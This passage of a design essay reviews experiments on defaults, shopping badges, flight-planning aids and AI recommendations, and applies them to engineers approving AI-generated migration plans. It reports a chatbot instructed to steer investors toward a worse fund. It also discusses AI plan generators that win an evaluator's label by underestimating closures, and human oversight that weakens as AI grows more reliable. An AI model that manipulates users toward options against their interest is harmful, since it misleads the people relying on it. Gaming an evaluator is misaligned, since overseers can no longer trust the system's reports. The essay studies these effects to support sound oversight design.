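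In November 2025, Altinger, Maher and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. They gave 402 US primary care physicians two imaginary cases online. One was an updated version of the hip case. In the other, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Half of the physicians saw one alternative to the existing plan in each case, and the rest saw two or more.

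Physicians chose an alternative in 62% of decisions when they were offered two or more, compared with 44% when they were offered one. The difference was larger in the back pain case (56% versus 31%) than in the hip case (68% versus 58%). Offering more than two alternatives made no clear difference. In the back pain case, 55% of physicians chose an alternative when offered two, 59% when offered three and 55% when offered four.

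Physicians clicking at random would also have left the existing plan more often as the list grew, 50% of the time with one alternative, 67% with two and 80% with four. The rate stayed flat beyond two alternatives, which counts against that explanation, though each of these groups had fewer than 70 people. In the two main groups, women were 58% of those who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more, and the main analysis didn't adjust for this difference.

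Altinger and colleagues think their result may differ from the 1995 one because they matched the alternatives more carefully, or because doctors now know more about treating hip arthritis. A 2006 study also failed to reproduce the 1995 finding. Given both results, the 1995 experiment is a poor reason to hide plans B and C from an engineer.

These findings don't establish that more plans lead to better choices. Altinger and colleagues counted any change from the existing treatment, and designed the cases so that keeping it was also reasonable. In the sepsis experiment, which did measure the quality of choices, doctors who saw two or three options did no better than doctors without AI.

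The list also contained one opioid and several alternatives, all anti-inflammatories, which physicians may have taken as a hint that anti-inflammatories were the better choice. Altinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which doctors chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the form grouped those treatments on one line and listed the milder ones separately.

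A plan generator could influence an engineer in the same way without labeling any of the plans. If it offered three variations on an overnight closure and one plan that kept the shop open, the list would steer her toward closing. Designers who want her to compare approaches should therefore make the plans differ in substance and group minor variations under one heading.

### When the default value is wrong

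Defaults in hospital software have also contributed to errors. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) searched reports from 2004 to early 2013 of problems with electronic records. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, 487 of the 1,249 reports contained the word "default", and 324 of those concerned default values in the software.

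Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values* lists the most common types of error: 200 in the timing of treatment, 71 wrong doses and 28 problems with functions that stop an order automatically. Where the reports identified a source, the most common was failure to change a default, with 128 cases. In 19 others, the software had overwritten a value the user had entered. Even a doctor who chooses a dose carefully won't catch that kind of error without checking the order again afterwards.

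Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* reports that 97% of the mistakes were harmless and four caused harm. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors* describes one case in which a patient received morphine too soon after the previous dose, and another in which the default dose of a muscle relaxant was higher than the prescriber had intended.

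These figures can't show how often defaults cause errors, because nobody counted the orders in which a default was right or prevented a mistake. Searching for the word "default" probably also missed cases, since a doctor who never noticed a prefilled number would have had no reason to mention it in a report.

Nine reports involved defaults that no longer matched medical practice. A plan generator could have the same problem if it kept recommending a backup method that the company had abandoned. The Authority advised hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell values they entered from values the system supplied. In a migration plan, the AI could flag each figure it filled in itself, such as the two weeks for which plan B runs both databases, so that the engineer knows which numbers no one has decided yet.

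## What a label does to the unmarked options: evidence from shopping badges

Doctors can leave a preselected order in place without noticing it, so hospital defaults don't show what a recommendation does by itself. Shopping badges are better evidence because the shopper still has to act. An "Amazon's Choice" badge doesn't put a product in anyone's cart, and buying a product without the badge takes just as many clicks. Any sales the badge adds therefore come from people who chose to buy the product, just as people would have to choose plan A if it were only labeled "recommended". Badged products also appear among many competitors, so researchers can see what happens to the products without a badge.

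The same badge can become a default when there is no screen. Modern Retail's *'They don't have as much value'* (2021) reports that if a customer tells Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to order a puzzle set, Alexa automatically picks the one labeled Amazon's Choice. A designer who labels plans on a screen should check what the label does in a voice or text-only version.

### How much of the advantage comes from the badge

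Estimates of the badge's effect on sales vary widely. *Ever Wonder How a Product Becomes ‘Amazon’s Choice’?* (Morris, 2019) cites a consultancy's estimate that sales rise by up to 300% when a product gains the badge and fall by 30% when it loses it. According to Modern Retail, Profitero found in 2018 that the badge increased the share of visitors who bought a product by 25%. Comparisons like these can easily overstate the badge's effect, because Amazon tends to award it to products that shoppers already like.

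Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026), in *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, studied which products get the badge and what it does. Over 50 days they collected more than 200,000 search results covering over 90,000 products, about 1.3% of which had the badge. The badged products tended to be cheaper and better rated than the others, and Amazon was more likely to sell or ship them itself.

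The researchers then ran an experiment on Amazon's live search pages, using a browser extension that could hide the badge or move it to another product. *The Power of the Badge*, a 190 Research Blog summary from the researchers' own research center, reports that people were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click on a badged product than on others and 11.6 points more likely to add it to their cart. When the extension hid or moved the badge, products that lost it kept 53% of their advantage in clicks and 42% in cart additions.

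On these figures, the badge itself accounts for about 7.4 points of the 15.8-point advantage in clicks and 6.7 points of the 11.6-point advantage in cart additions. The products would have had the rest without it. Similarly, if engineers choose the marked plan far more often than the others in a plan generator's approval logs, part of the reason may be that the marked plan is better.

But the advantage that remains without the badge can come from the product's position in the search results, which Amazon controls, as well as from its merit. Lill and colleagues estimated the effects of search rank and of eligibility for Prime, Amazon's fast delivery service, more precisely than the effect of the badge. Similarly, removing the word "recommended" from plan A while still listing it first would remove only one of the cues in its favor.

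It is also uncertain how much the badge contributes and how much the product does. According to the paper's abstract, displaying the badge only "tends to" increase clicks and cart additions, and the effects are "estimated with uncertainty". Moving the badge also takes it from one product and gives it to a competitor. Results that combine hidden and moved badges may therefore exaggerate what a product would lose if no product had a badge, just as comparing two opposite defaults exaggerates the effect of adding one.

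The audit provides a partial check. When a product gained the badge, its sales performance improved by 11.5 percentage points. The improvement disappeared when the product lost the badge, even though it kept its better search position. This would make sense if the badge itself attracted buyers. But a product may also lose its badge because its price has risen or its ratings have fallen, either of which would reduce sales anyway.

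### Gains and losses around the badge

Someone who buys a product because of its badge might otherwise have bought a competing product or nothing at all. Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024), in *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, studied how a badge affects competitors, using an experiment at a large online marketplace for freelance work such as translation and graphic design. For 27 days in 2019, the company randomly assigned 598,772 users to see or not see an endorsement badge in their search results.

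The company chose which services were eligible for the badge using a secret formula that included price, ratings and completed orders, and 1.2% qualified. Freelancers couldn't pay for the badge, and the company showed at most one on each page of results. The company used the same ranking method for both groups, so the experiment measures a mark effect by comparing orders for the same services with and without the badge.

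In the group that could see badges, 35% of users never came across an eligible service, so the main results compare users who saw a badge with users in the other group who saw a service that would have had one. The table shows how the badge changed clicks and orders. "Near" means in the same row of results as the endorsed service or the row directly above or below, and a "similar" price means within $5.

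| Services | Change in clicks | Change in orders |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | +25.0% | +40.6% |
| All unendorsed | +2.0% | +2.2% |
| Unendorsed, near the endorsed one | −1.6% | −4.3% |
| Unendorsed, farther away | +1.5% | +4.2% |
| Unendorsed, similar price | +0.4% | −3.0% (could be chance) |
| Unendorsed, different price | +1.3% (could be chance) | +3.6% |

Endorsed services received about 2% of all orders in the group without badges and about 3% in the group with them. This was a large relative increase, but people still ordered mostly unendorsed services. Many of their searches, however, would have shown no badge at all.

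Services without a badge gained overall, which the researchers had not expected. People who saw a badge looked at more listings and placed 3.1% more orders, and two thirds of the additional orders went to services without one. Bairathi and colleagues think people took the badge as a sign that the company was checking quality, and so expected more from everything on the site. Consistent with this, people who had seen a badge in one category later placed about 6.6% more orders in other categories where they saw none. The effect on browsing also persisted when people had seen the badge before, whereas an effect of curiosity about something new would probably have faded.

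The overall gain for unendorsed services is much less certain than the gain for endorsed ones. Across all 598,772 users, including those who never came across an eligible service, orders for endorsed services rose by 38.3%, while orders for unendorsed services rose by about 0.5%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether people would otherwise have placed the extra orders on a competing website.

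Services near the badge lost orders, while services farther away gained them. Bairathi and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, because the badge drew people's eyes away from the listings around it. Services priced similarly to the endorsed one didn't benefit either, perhaps because people who wanted to spend that much chose the endorsed one.

Frequent customers responded more strongly to the badge. For each order a person had placed in the two weeks before the experiment, the badge's effect on orders for endorsed services was about 1.7% larger. The badge also increased total orders by 8.5% more among people registered as business users than among personal users, although the difference for endorsed services alone could be due to chance. So an engineer who uses a coding agent every day may not learn to ignore its labels. But these results concern frequent buyers, who aren't necessarily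 good judges of a freelancer's work.

### Badges that buyers can check

How much weight a badge deserves depends partly on its basis. Luo, Kumar and Yazdanmehr (2026), in *AI Nudging and Decision Quality*, distinguish traceable badges such as "Best Seller", which follow a rule that buyers can understand, from opaque ones such as "Amazon's Choice", which an algorithm assigns for reasons buyers can't see. For the migration, "shortest closure" would be traceable because the engineer can compare the hours in the three plans. "Recommended" would be opaque unless the system gave its reasons.

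The researchers tested both kinds of badge with 837 US college students, who chose among six products on a simulated shopping page. The task description specified what they were looking for. One product had either a "Best Seller" badge or an opaque one modeled on Amazon's Choice, and that product either matched or conflicted with the description.

Luo and colleagues found that students rated the traceable badge as slightly more transparent than the opaque one (5.08 against 4.74). The difference was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that many people don't think much about where a badge comes from. This is another reason to show the figures beside a label such as "shortest closure".

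Students who considered the badge more transparent were more confident in their choice. This relationship was stronger when the badge matched the task than when it conflicted with it (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.13). The researchers conclude that transparency raises confidence, though less when the recommendation is unsuitable. But students rated the badge's transparency after choosing, so feeling confident may have led them to rate it higher.

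Confidence is also a poor measure of whether someone decided well, since some of the insurance buyers felt sure of the wrong plan. In an earlier run of the experiment with 506 people, Luo and colleagues reported average confidence between 5.4 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale in all four groups, so people felt fairly sure even when the badge conflicted with what they were looking for. *Why I Chose the Product I Didn’t Want?* (2023) had predicted that a conflicting badge would change people's preferences, and that an opaque badge would change them more than a traceable one. The confidence figures can't show whether either prediction was right, because someone can be equally sure after following a badge or rejecting it.

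People can sometimes learn from experience how reliable an opaque badge is. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) describes a study of eBay, which changed the criteria for a badge without explicitly telling buyers. The badge was equally noticeable across product categories, but it had more influence in those where eBay's own measures of service were closely related to customers' satisfaction, apparently because buyers had learned where it was reliable.

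The engineer has fewer chances to learn this way. She may run one large migration a year, and she can learn little from its outcome about whether the evaluator ranked the three plans correctly. So if the label is opaque, she needs the reasons for it when she chooses.

### The dispute over Amazon's criteria

In August 2019, US senators Bob Menendez and Richard Blumenthal asked Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, how products earned the Amazon's Choice badge. In their letter, quoted in The Lakewood Scoop's *Menendez, Blumenthal Want to Know What “Amazon’s Choice” Badge Really Means*, they pointed out that a search for dish soap returned more than 20,000 products. With so many to choose from, shoppers were relying on the badge, and the senators feared it was leading some of them to inferior products.

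US senators were concerned that Amazon assigned its "Amazon's Choice" badge arbitrarily or on the basis of fake reviews. The Star's *US senators ask Amazon CEO if ‘Amazon’s Choice’ deceives consumers* (2019) reports that they also questioned whether Amazon used the badge to promote its own products. They gave the company until September 16 to explain whether employees or algorithms picked the products, and whether sellers could apply or pay for the badge.

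In its reply, Amazon listed popularity, available stock, customer reviews, price, contacts with customer service, return rates and product quality. As of early 2021 it had not disclosed all the factors behind the badge, according to Modern Retail. Even with a complete list, a shopper couldn't check a particular badge without knowing how much each factor counted. If an AI explained its label with "based on downtime, cost and risk", the engineer would have the same problem, because she couldn't tell which of the three had determined the recommendation.

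Sellers manipulated the badge even though its criteria were vague. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that some sellers asked people on social media to follow a link containing a search term such as "puzzle sets" and buy the product, then paid them back. Amazon's algorithm then counted the product as popular with people searching for that term. Few customers seemed to realize that an algorithm assigned most of the badges, so they could easily take one as Amazon's personal approval. Journalists found badges on a false medical cure containing industrial bleach and on children's products that failed safety standards. Amazon tended to remove such badges after reporters pointed them out.

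Sellers told Modern Retail that by February 2021 the badge had become harder to manipulate and moved between products more quickly. One estimated that it used to triple a product's sales but now multiplied them by 1.5 to 2. Amazon was also showing more recommendations written by people. According to the German marketing site OMT, the badge has since split into several versions with their own criteria, including "Overall Pick", "New Arrival Pick" and "Popular Brand Pick". These names give shoppers at least some idea of what the badge is for.

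Lill and colleagues found that products sold or shipped by Amazon were more likely to have the badge, so the senators' question about Amazon's own products remains relevant. The finding doesn't prove favoritism, since Amazon may deliver faster or get fewer returns, and return rates are among the factors it listed. But a shopper can't tell a deserved advantage from an unfair one if the criteria are secret, and the engineer has the same problem if the company that makes the evaluator also wrote plan A.

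Manipulation like that by sellers could also arise in systems where several AIs write competing plans. If an evaluator favors short closures, developers who keep the generators whose plans win the label most often may end up selecting those that underestimate how long a closure will last. Hiding the criteria would give only limited protection, because developers could infer them from which plans win. The evaluator should instead check the estimates, for example by timing part of the migration on a copy of the database.

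### What carries over to a list of three plans

The freelance experiment is good evidence that a label can change choices even when nothing is preselected and the alternatives are just as easy to choose. Both that finding and the loss of orders for neighboring services probably apply to plans. In *One Badge, Many Winners*, a summary for general readers, Bairathi and colleagues tell sellers they have little reason to worry about a competitor's badge unless their listing is directly beside it. On a screen with three plans, B and C are always beside plan A, and all three do the same job.

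Unmarked services gained overall because people browsed further and ordered more. That can't happen with the engineer, who wants only one migration and has no more pages to browse. Any increase in plan A's share has to come from B, C or the option to refuse all three.

If a badge makes a whole website seem better checked, a "recommended" label might make the whole set of plans seem better checked, including the unmarked ones. The engineer might then be less willing to reject all three plans when they share a flaw, such as a missing backup. A marketplace benefits when fewer people leave without ordering, but an approver sometimes needs to reject every plan. The experiment didn't test whether people became worse at rejecting bad services, so this is a guess.

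The size of the effect can't be applied directly to a choice of plans. An increase of 40.6% adds less than one percentage point for services with 2% of orders, but it would add almost 14 points for a plan that a third of engineers would choose anyway, raising its share from 33% to 47%. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same percentage increase in both cases.

Clicks on endorsed services rose by 25.0% and orders by 40.6%, so orders per click rose by about 12%. Most of the increase in orders therefore came from more people opening the services' pages, and the rest from visitors being more likely to order. This division is rough, because the additional visitors may have been more or less interested than the usual ones. But it suggests that a label matters more when the engineer sees only the plans' titles and has to decide which one to open than when all three plans are fully visible.

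Shopping mistakes are also usually cheap. In the two weeks before the freelance experiment, the services people bought cost about $36 on average. At that price, following a badge can make more sense than spending an hour comparing translators. The engineer has more to lose and so more reason to check, but three technical plans are harder to compare than prices and star ratings. We can't tell from the shopping experiments which difference matters more.

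A direct test would use a short list on which the researchers already know the best and worst options. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) created such a list for *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. They asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, where one product was better than the rest and one was worse. Researchers could test labels the same way by moving a badge from product to product, including onto the worst one.

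## What happens when the marked option is wrong

Supporters of marks can point to the gains when an evaluator picks well, as the Medicare software seems to have done. Opponents reply that marking a bad plan may lead people to choose worse than they would have without a mark. Both can be right about the same evaluator. If it marks the best plan nine times and a damaging one once, the mistake could cost the shop more than the nine good marks saved.

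Most experiments on defaults and badges can't show what happens when the favored option is wrong, because it was usually reasonable. In the early 1990s, aviation researchers began testing how professionals choose a plan when a computer gives them bad advice.

### A computer that proposed a poor route

Airline crews sometimes have to change route in flight to avoid a storm, and they must weigh safety against fuel and time. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a program that showed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel use and arrival time of up to four routes. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the program.

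In the sketching version, pilots drew a route from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in the details. In the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route at the start. Pilots in this group were told they could accept the proposal, keep the original route or develop their own.

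All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program proposed a poor route. It treated the forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was safer. Pilots with the constraints version got the same eastern route if they asked for no turbulence and no rain.

| Version | Pilots who took the poor eastern route |
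|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same study, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in ten.

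The pilots' behaviour before choosing is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots with the constraints version. Several created the western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering that the storms beside it might grow. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

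An engineer could make the same mistake even after reading all three migration plans. She might find one drawback in B and one in C, then return to A, the marked plan, without having looked for its drawbacks. So getting her to open the other plans is not enough to prevent the mistake.

The first case suggests why drawing a route helped. To complete a northern detour, sketchers had to zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn toward its destination, which showed them how close the turn came to the storm. Six of the ten took a wider path. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions accepted the computer's tighter route, mostly after looking only at the national map. Both paths were acceptable. Layton and colleagues argue that calling such behavior "overreliance" explains little, because the program's design affected what the pilots looked at. Similarly, an engineer who writes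 the migration steps herself has to decide when to copy the orders table, and may realize that new orders could arrive during the copy, which she might not think about when reading a finished plan.

The computer's suggestions were useful in the second case. The pilots could pass a storm on either side, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never checked the winds on the map. Everyone with the automatic version went north. Sketchers also made mistakes in the third case: one drew the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer, and another flew around the whole storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. In the fourth case, where pilots reasonably disagreed about the best route, which version they used made no clear difference.

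The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between performance and the amount or type of flying experience.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude from both groups that an early recommendation can influence both how people assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives. Dispatchers at work may be harder to sway. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from route-planning software in a six-month trial that began in 2020. Many of these suggestions offered small improvements, such as saving a few minutes, so a dispatcher who declined one still had a workable route.

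Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could propose the best route in each direction and leave the pilot to compare them. This is close to showing plans A, B and C with none marked. They expected this to make pilots look at the weather again but hadn't tested it. They also warned that pilots might consider only the routes on offer and fail to notice that one was poor or that a better one was missing.

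### Describing a problem or recommending an action

A computer can also help by describing the situation and leaving the response to the person. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared this kind of help with a recommendation. In a simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches, most with ice building up on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had a "status display" that showed where the ice was, nine had a "command display" that showed how to respond, and nine had neither.

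Both displays helped pilots when accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than those with none. The harm was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar kinds of icing.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that the aircraft stalled (lost lift) 30% of the time without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information therefore added about five times as many stalls as accurate information prevented.

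The information was accurate 70% of the time, so pilots with a display would have stalled in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more often than pilots without one. This estimate is rough because Bragg and colleagues don't separate the two displays in these figures, and the approaches with wrong information may have been harder in other ways.

For the migration, "plan A closes the shop for eight hours" is like a status display, and "recommended" is like a command display. Either can be wrong. The label lets the engineer choose a plan without working out what the closure would mean for the shop. With the estimate, she still has to work that out, and she may notice while doing so that eight hours is too short for a database of that size.

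Bragg and colleagues would still use a command display when a pilot has to act immediately, as in a stall, even if the command is sometimes wrong. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. The engineer usually has time to decide on a migration. If the database had just failed and the shop was losing orders every minute, a single recommended action might serve her better.

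*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a system that supports pilots earlier, by helping them evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight. It gives no recommendations, to avoid biasing them. A plan generator could likewise show the engineer the size of each table and the number of orders per hour before it offers any plans, so that she can check the plans against those figures.

### How much evidence people require

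A mark can change which mistakes people make even if the total number stays about the same. Signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no judgments, can reveal this because it measures sensitivity and criterion separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence she needs before she says yes.

Suppose an engineer reviews many plans, some sound and some flawed, and approves or rejects each one. Her hit rate *H* is the share of sound plans she approves. Her false alarm rate *F* is the share of flawed plans she approves. The two measures are

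d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling sound plans from flawed ones. A negative *c* means she approves plans on little evidence, and a positive *c* means she requires a lot.

The table compares her decisions on unmarked plans with her decisions when the system recommends every plan.

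| | No mark | Every plan recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved (*H*) | 69% | 84% |
| Flawed plans approved (*F*) | 31% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | −0.50 |
| Accuracy if half the plans are flawed | 69% | 67% |

She now approves 50 of every 100 flawed plans, up from 31, even though she can tell flawed plans from sound ones as well as before and her accuracy has fallen by only two points. If rejecting a sound plan wastes an hour and approving a flawed one loses a day of orders, the recommendations have done serious harm that barely shows in her accuracy.

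Benk and Miller looked for this kind of shift in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. In each of 20 puzzles, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some of the words were misleading. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group worked without the AI. Three groups saw its recommendation, one with nothing else, one with an explanation and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

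Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower for people who saw only a recommendation, 0.21 lower for those who could also explore other interpretations, and 0.34 lower for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation also lowered their criterion further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

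People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Recommendations arguably gave the same accuracy in 60% of the time. This favors marking an option if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but approving a bad migration usually does more harm than rejecting a good one.

Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a "hidden bias", which assumes that people's unaided standard was right. But the baseline criterion was well above zero (1.16), so people were generally reluctant to say that a theme was present. A recommendation that made them less reluctant may have corrected a bias as well as creating one. The result is good evidence that recommendations change how much evidence people require, but not that the change was harmful in this task.

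People who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. However, their participants were members of the public. A more direct test would include real experts and compare how far a recommendation moves each group's criterion. The conclusion does agree with what Layton and colleagues saw among the pilots.

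### Advice from a chatbot that promotes one option

The evaluators in these studies gave bad advice by mistake, but a company can also instruct an AI to favor one option. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested this in an experiment where one option was always worse than the other.

Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. Someone who invested all 100 units would keep (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each payment in fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 in fund B, before any change in the index. Fund B was therefore better for this person whether the index rose or fell. Fund A was better for anyone who invested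 66 units or less.

The researchers randomly instructed a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote one of the funds. Each participant had to send it at least one message. In one version, the chatbot came from the participant's bank, and the participant knew that the bank might earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Other investors got advice from a human participant who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The study included 300 investors without advice and 600 in each of the three groups with advice.

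| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advice promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot with no stated owner raised that share by 23.5 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99% of the time. Its bad advice came from its instructions, so testing the model without them wouldn't have revealed it.

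Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference, but participants didn't know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct. In Altmann and colleagues' card game, players knew exactly which answer paid the default-setter, and they discounted the advice accordingly. A notice that "we may earn money from your choice" is therefore less useful to the engineer than "we earn more if you choose plan A". Even a specific notice might not be enough. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots led more people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce this effect.

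Human advisers helped people less than the chatbot did when promoting the better fund, and harmed them less when promoting the worse one. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the advice came from people who worked as financial advisers. The researchers think the chatbot's arguments were more persuasive, though they base this partly on scores from a separate instance of the same AI model.

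Unlike a static label, a chatbot can also answer objections. If the engineer can ask why the system recommends plan A, the answers may influence her more than the label did. An honest system could help her find a mistake, but one instructed to promote plan A could talk her out of her doubts.

### Reasons that persuade without helping

A written explanation of why an option is marked may not help people judge whether the mark is right. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 proposals for new products and services. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales increased people's reliance on the AI and did not strengthen their own judgment.

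*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology firm Okoone, reports that the researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. Recommendations without reasons brought evaluators' decisions closer to the experts', but adding reasons removed that improvement. When given reasons, evaluators became especially willing to follow a recommendation to reject, and they rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have kept.

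In both groups that saw the AI's recommendations, about 75% of decisions agreed with the AI, compared with 54% among people who worked alone. Seeing the recommendations therefore changed about 46% of the decisions that would otherwise have disagreed with the AI (21 of 46 percentage points). Agreement was about the same with and without a rationale, so the rationale seems to have mattered mainly by changing which recommendations people followed.

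The four experts could have been wrong, because nobody knows at this stage which proposals will succeed. But all three groups were judged against the same experts, so the comparison still shows that written reasons moved people away from expert opinion.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the project, reports that AI rationales influenced subjective assessments at all levels of expertise. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the criterion also dropped most when there were explanations.

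These results don't show that a system should hide its reasons. Johnson and colleagues' calculator helped insurance buyers by giving them a figure to compare across plans, whereas a written rationale mostly supports one conclusion. According to Okoone, the researchers propose testing explanations that give reasons for and against each option.

### The accuracy at which a mark pays

Whether a mark is worth showing depends on the evaluator's accuracy *a* and on what is at stake. Let *G* be the average gain from showing a correct mark instead of no mark, and *L* the average loss from showing a wrong one. The mark helps on average if

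*a* × *G* − (1 − *a*) × *L* > 0

which is the same as

*a* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a wrong mark does as much harm as a correct one does good, the evaluator has to be right more than half the time for marking to help on balance. That threshold rises to 90% if a wrong mark does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The earlier threshold for selective marking, the approver's accuracy *h*, is a special case of this rule. When people follow the mark, a correct one helps only if they would have chosen wrongly (probability 1 − *h*), and a wrong one hurts only if they would have chosen well (probability *h*). If every good choice is worth the same, *L* / (*G* + *L*) therefore equals *h*.

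The experiments give rough values for *G* and *L*, in percentage points. For flight planning, the table compares the automatic version with the sketching version, taking the gain from the second case and the loss from the third.

| Experiment | Gain when the advice was right | Loss when it was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft icing (stalls) | 11.9 | 58.9 | 83% |
| Choice of fund (chatbot with no stated owner) | 23.5 | 29.3 | 55% |
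| Flight planning (choice of route) | 40 | 30 | 43% |

The low figure for flight planning is misleading because it weights both mistakes equally. The computer's good suggestion saved eight minutes and some fuel, while its bad one sent aircraft between severe storms. If following the bad suggestion is 20 times as bad as missing the good one, the loss becomes 600 and the break-even accuracy rises to 94%.

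Plans C and A differ in the same way. Plan C is reversible, but plan A is hard to reverse once the shop has started taking orders on the new database. Suppose a bad version of plan C would cost the shop $1,000, a bad version of plan A would cost $50,000, and a correct mark on either is worth $500 on average, including the engineer's time. Suppose also that a wrong mark leads an extra 30 engineers in 100 to choose the bad plan, as in the flight-planning study.

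| | Plan C (reversible) | Plan A (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the bad plan runs | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Average loss from a wrong mark (*L*) | $300 | $15,000 |
| Average gain from a correct mark (*G*) | $500 | $500 |
| Break-even accuracy | 37.5% | 96.8% |
| Average result if the evaluator is right 80% of the time | $340 gain | $2,600 loss |

With these figures, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time should be allowed to mark plan C but not plan A. A designer can lower the break-even accuracy for plan A by reducing either the number of people who follow a wrong mark or the damage that results. If a commit-first design halved the number of extra engineers who chose the bad plan, the break-even accuracy would fall only to about 94%. If a tested backup cut the damage from $50,000 to $2,000, the break-even accuracy would fall to about 55%. When a bad plan could do great damage,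 making it reversible can help far more than changing how the mark works.

A company would also find it hard to establish that an evaluator is accurate enough to mark an irreversible plan. To be 95% confident that the evaluator is right more than 96.8% of the time, the company would need about 92 independent test migrations without a wrong mark. Few companies run that many, and tests on small databases might not show how well the evaluator works on large ones.

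The loss from a wrong mark can also grow as the evaluator improves, because people have less reason to check advice that is nearly always right. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose the evaluator improves from 97% to 98%, and engineers check so much less that a wrong mark on plan A now misleads 60 in 100 of them instead of 30. The average loss doubles to $30,000 and the break-even accuracy rises to 98.4%, so the mark, which was just worth showing before the improvement, no longer is.

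## How to tell a choice from a rubber stamp

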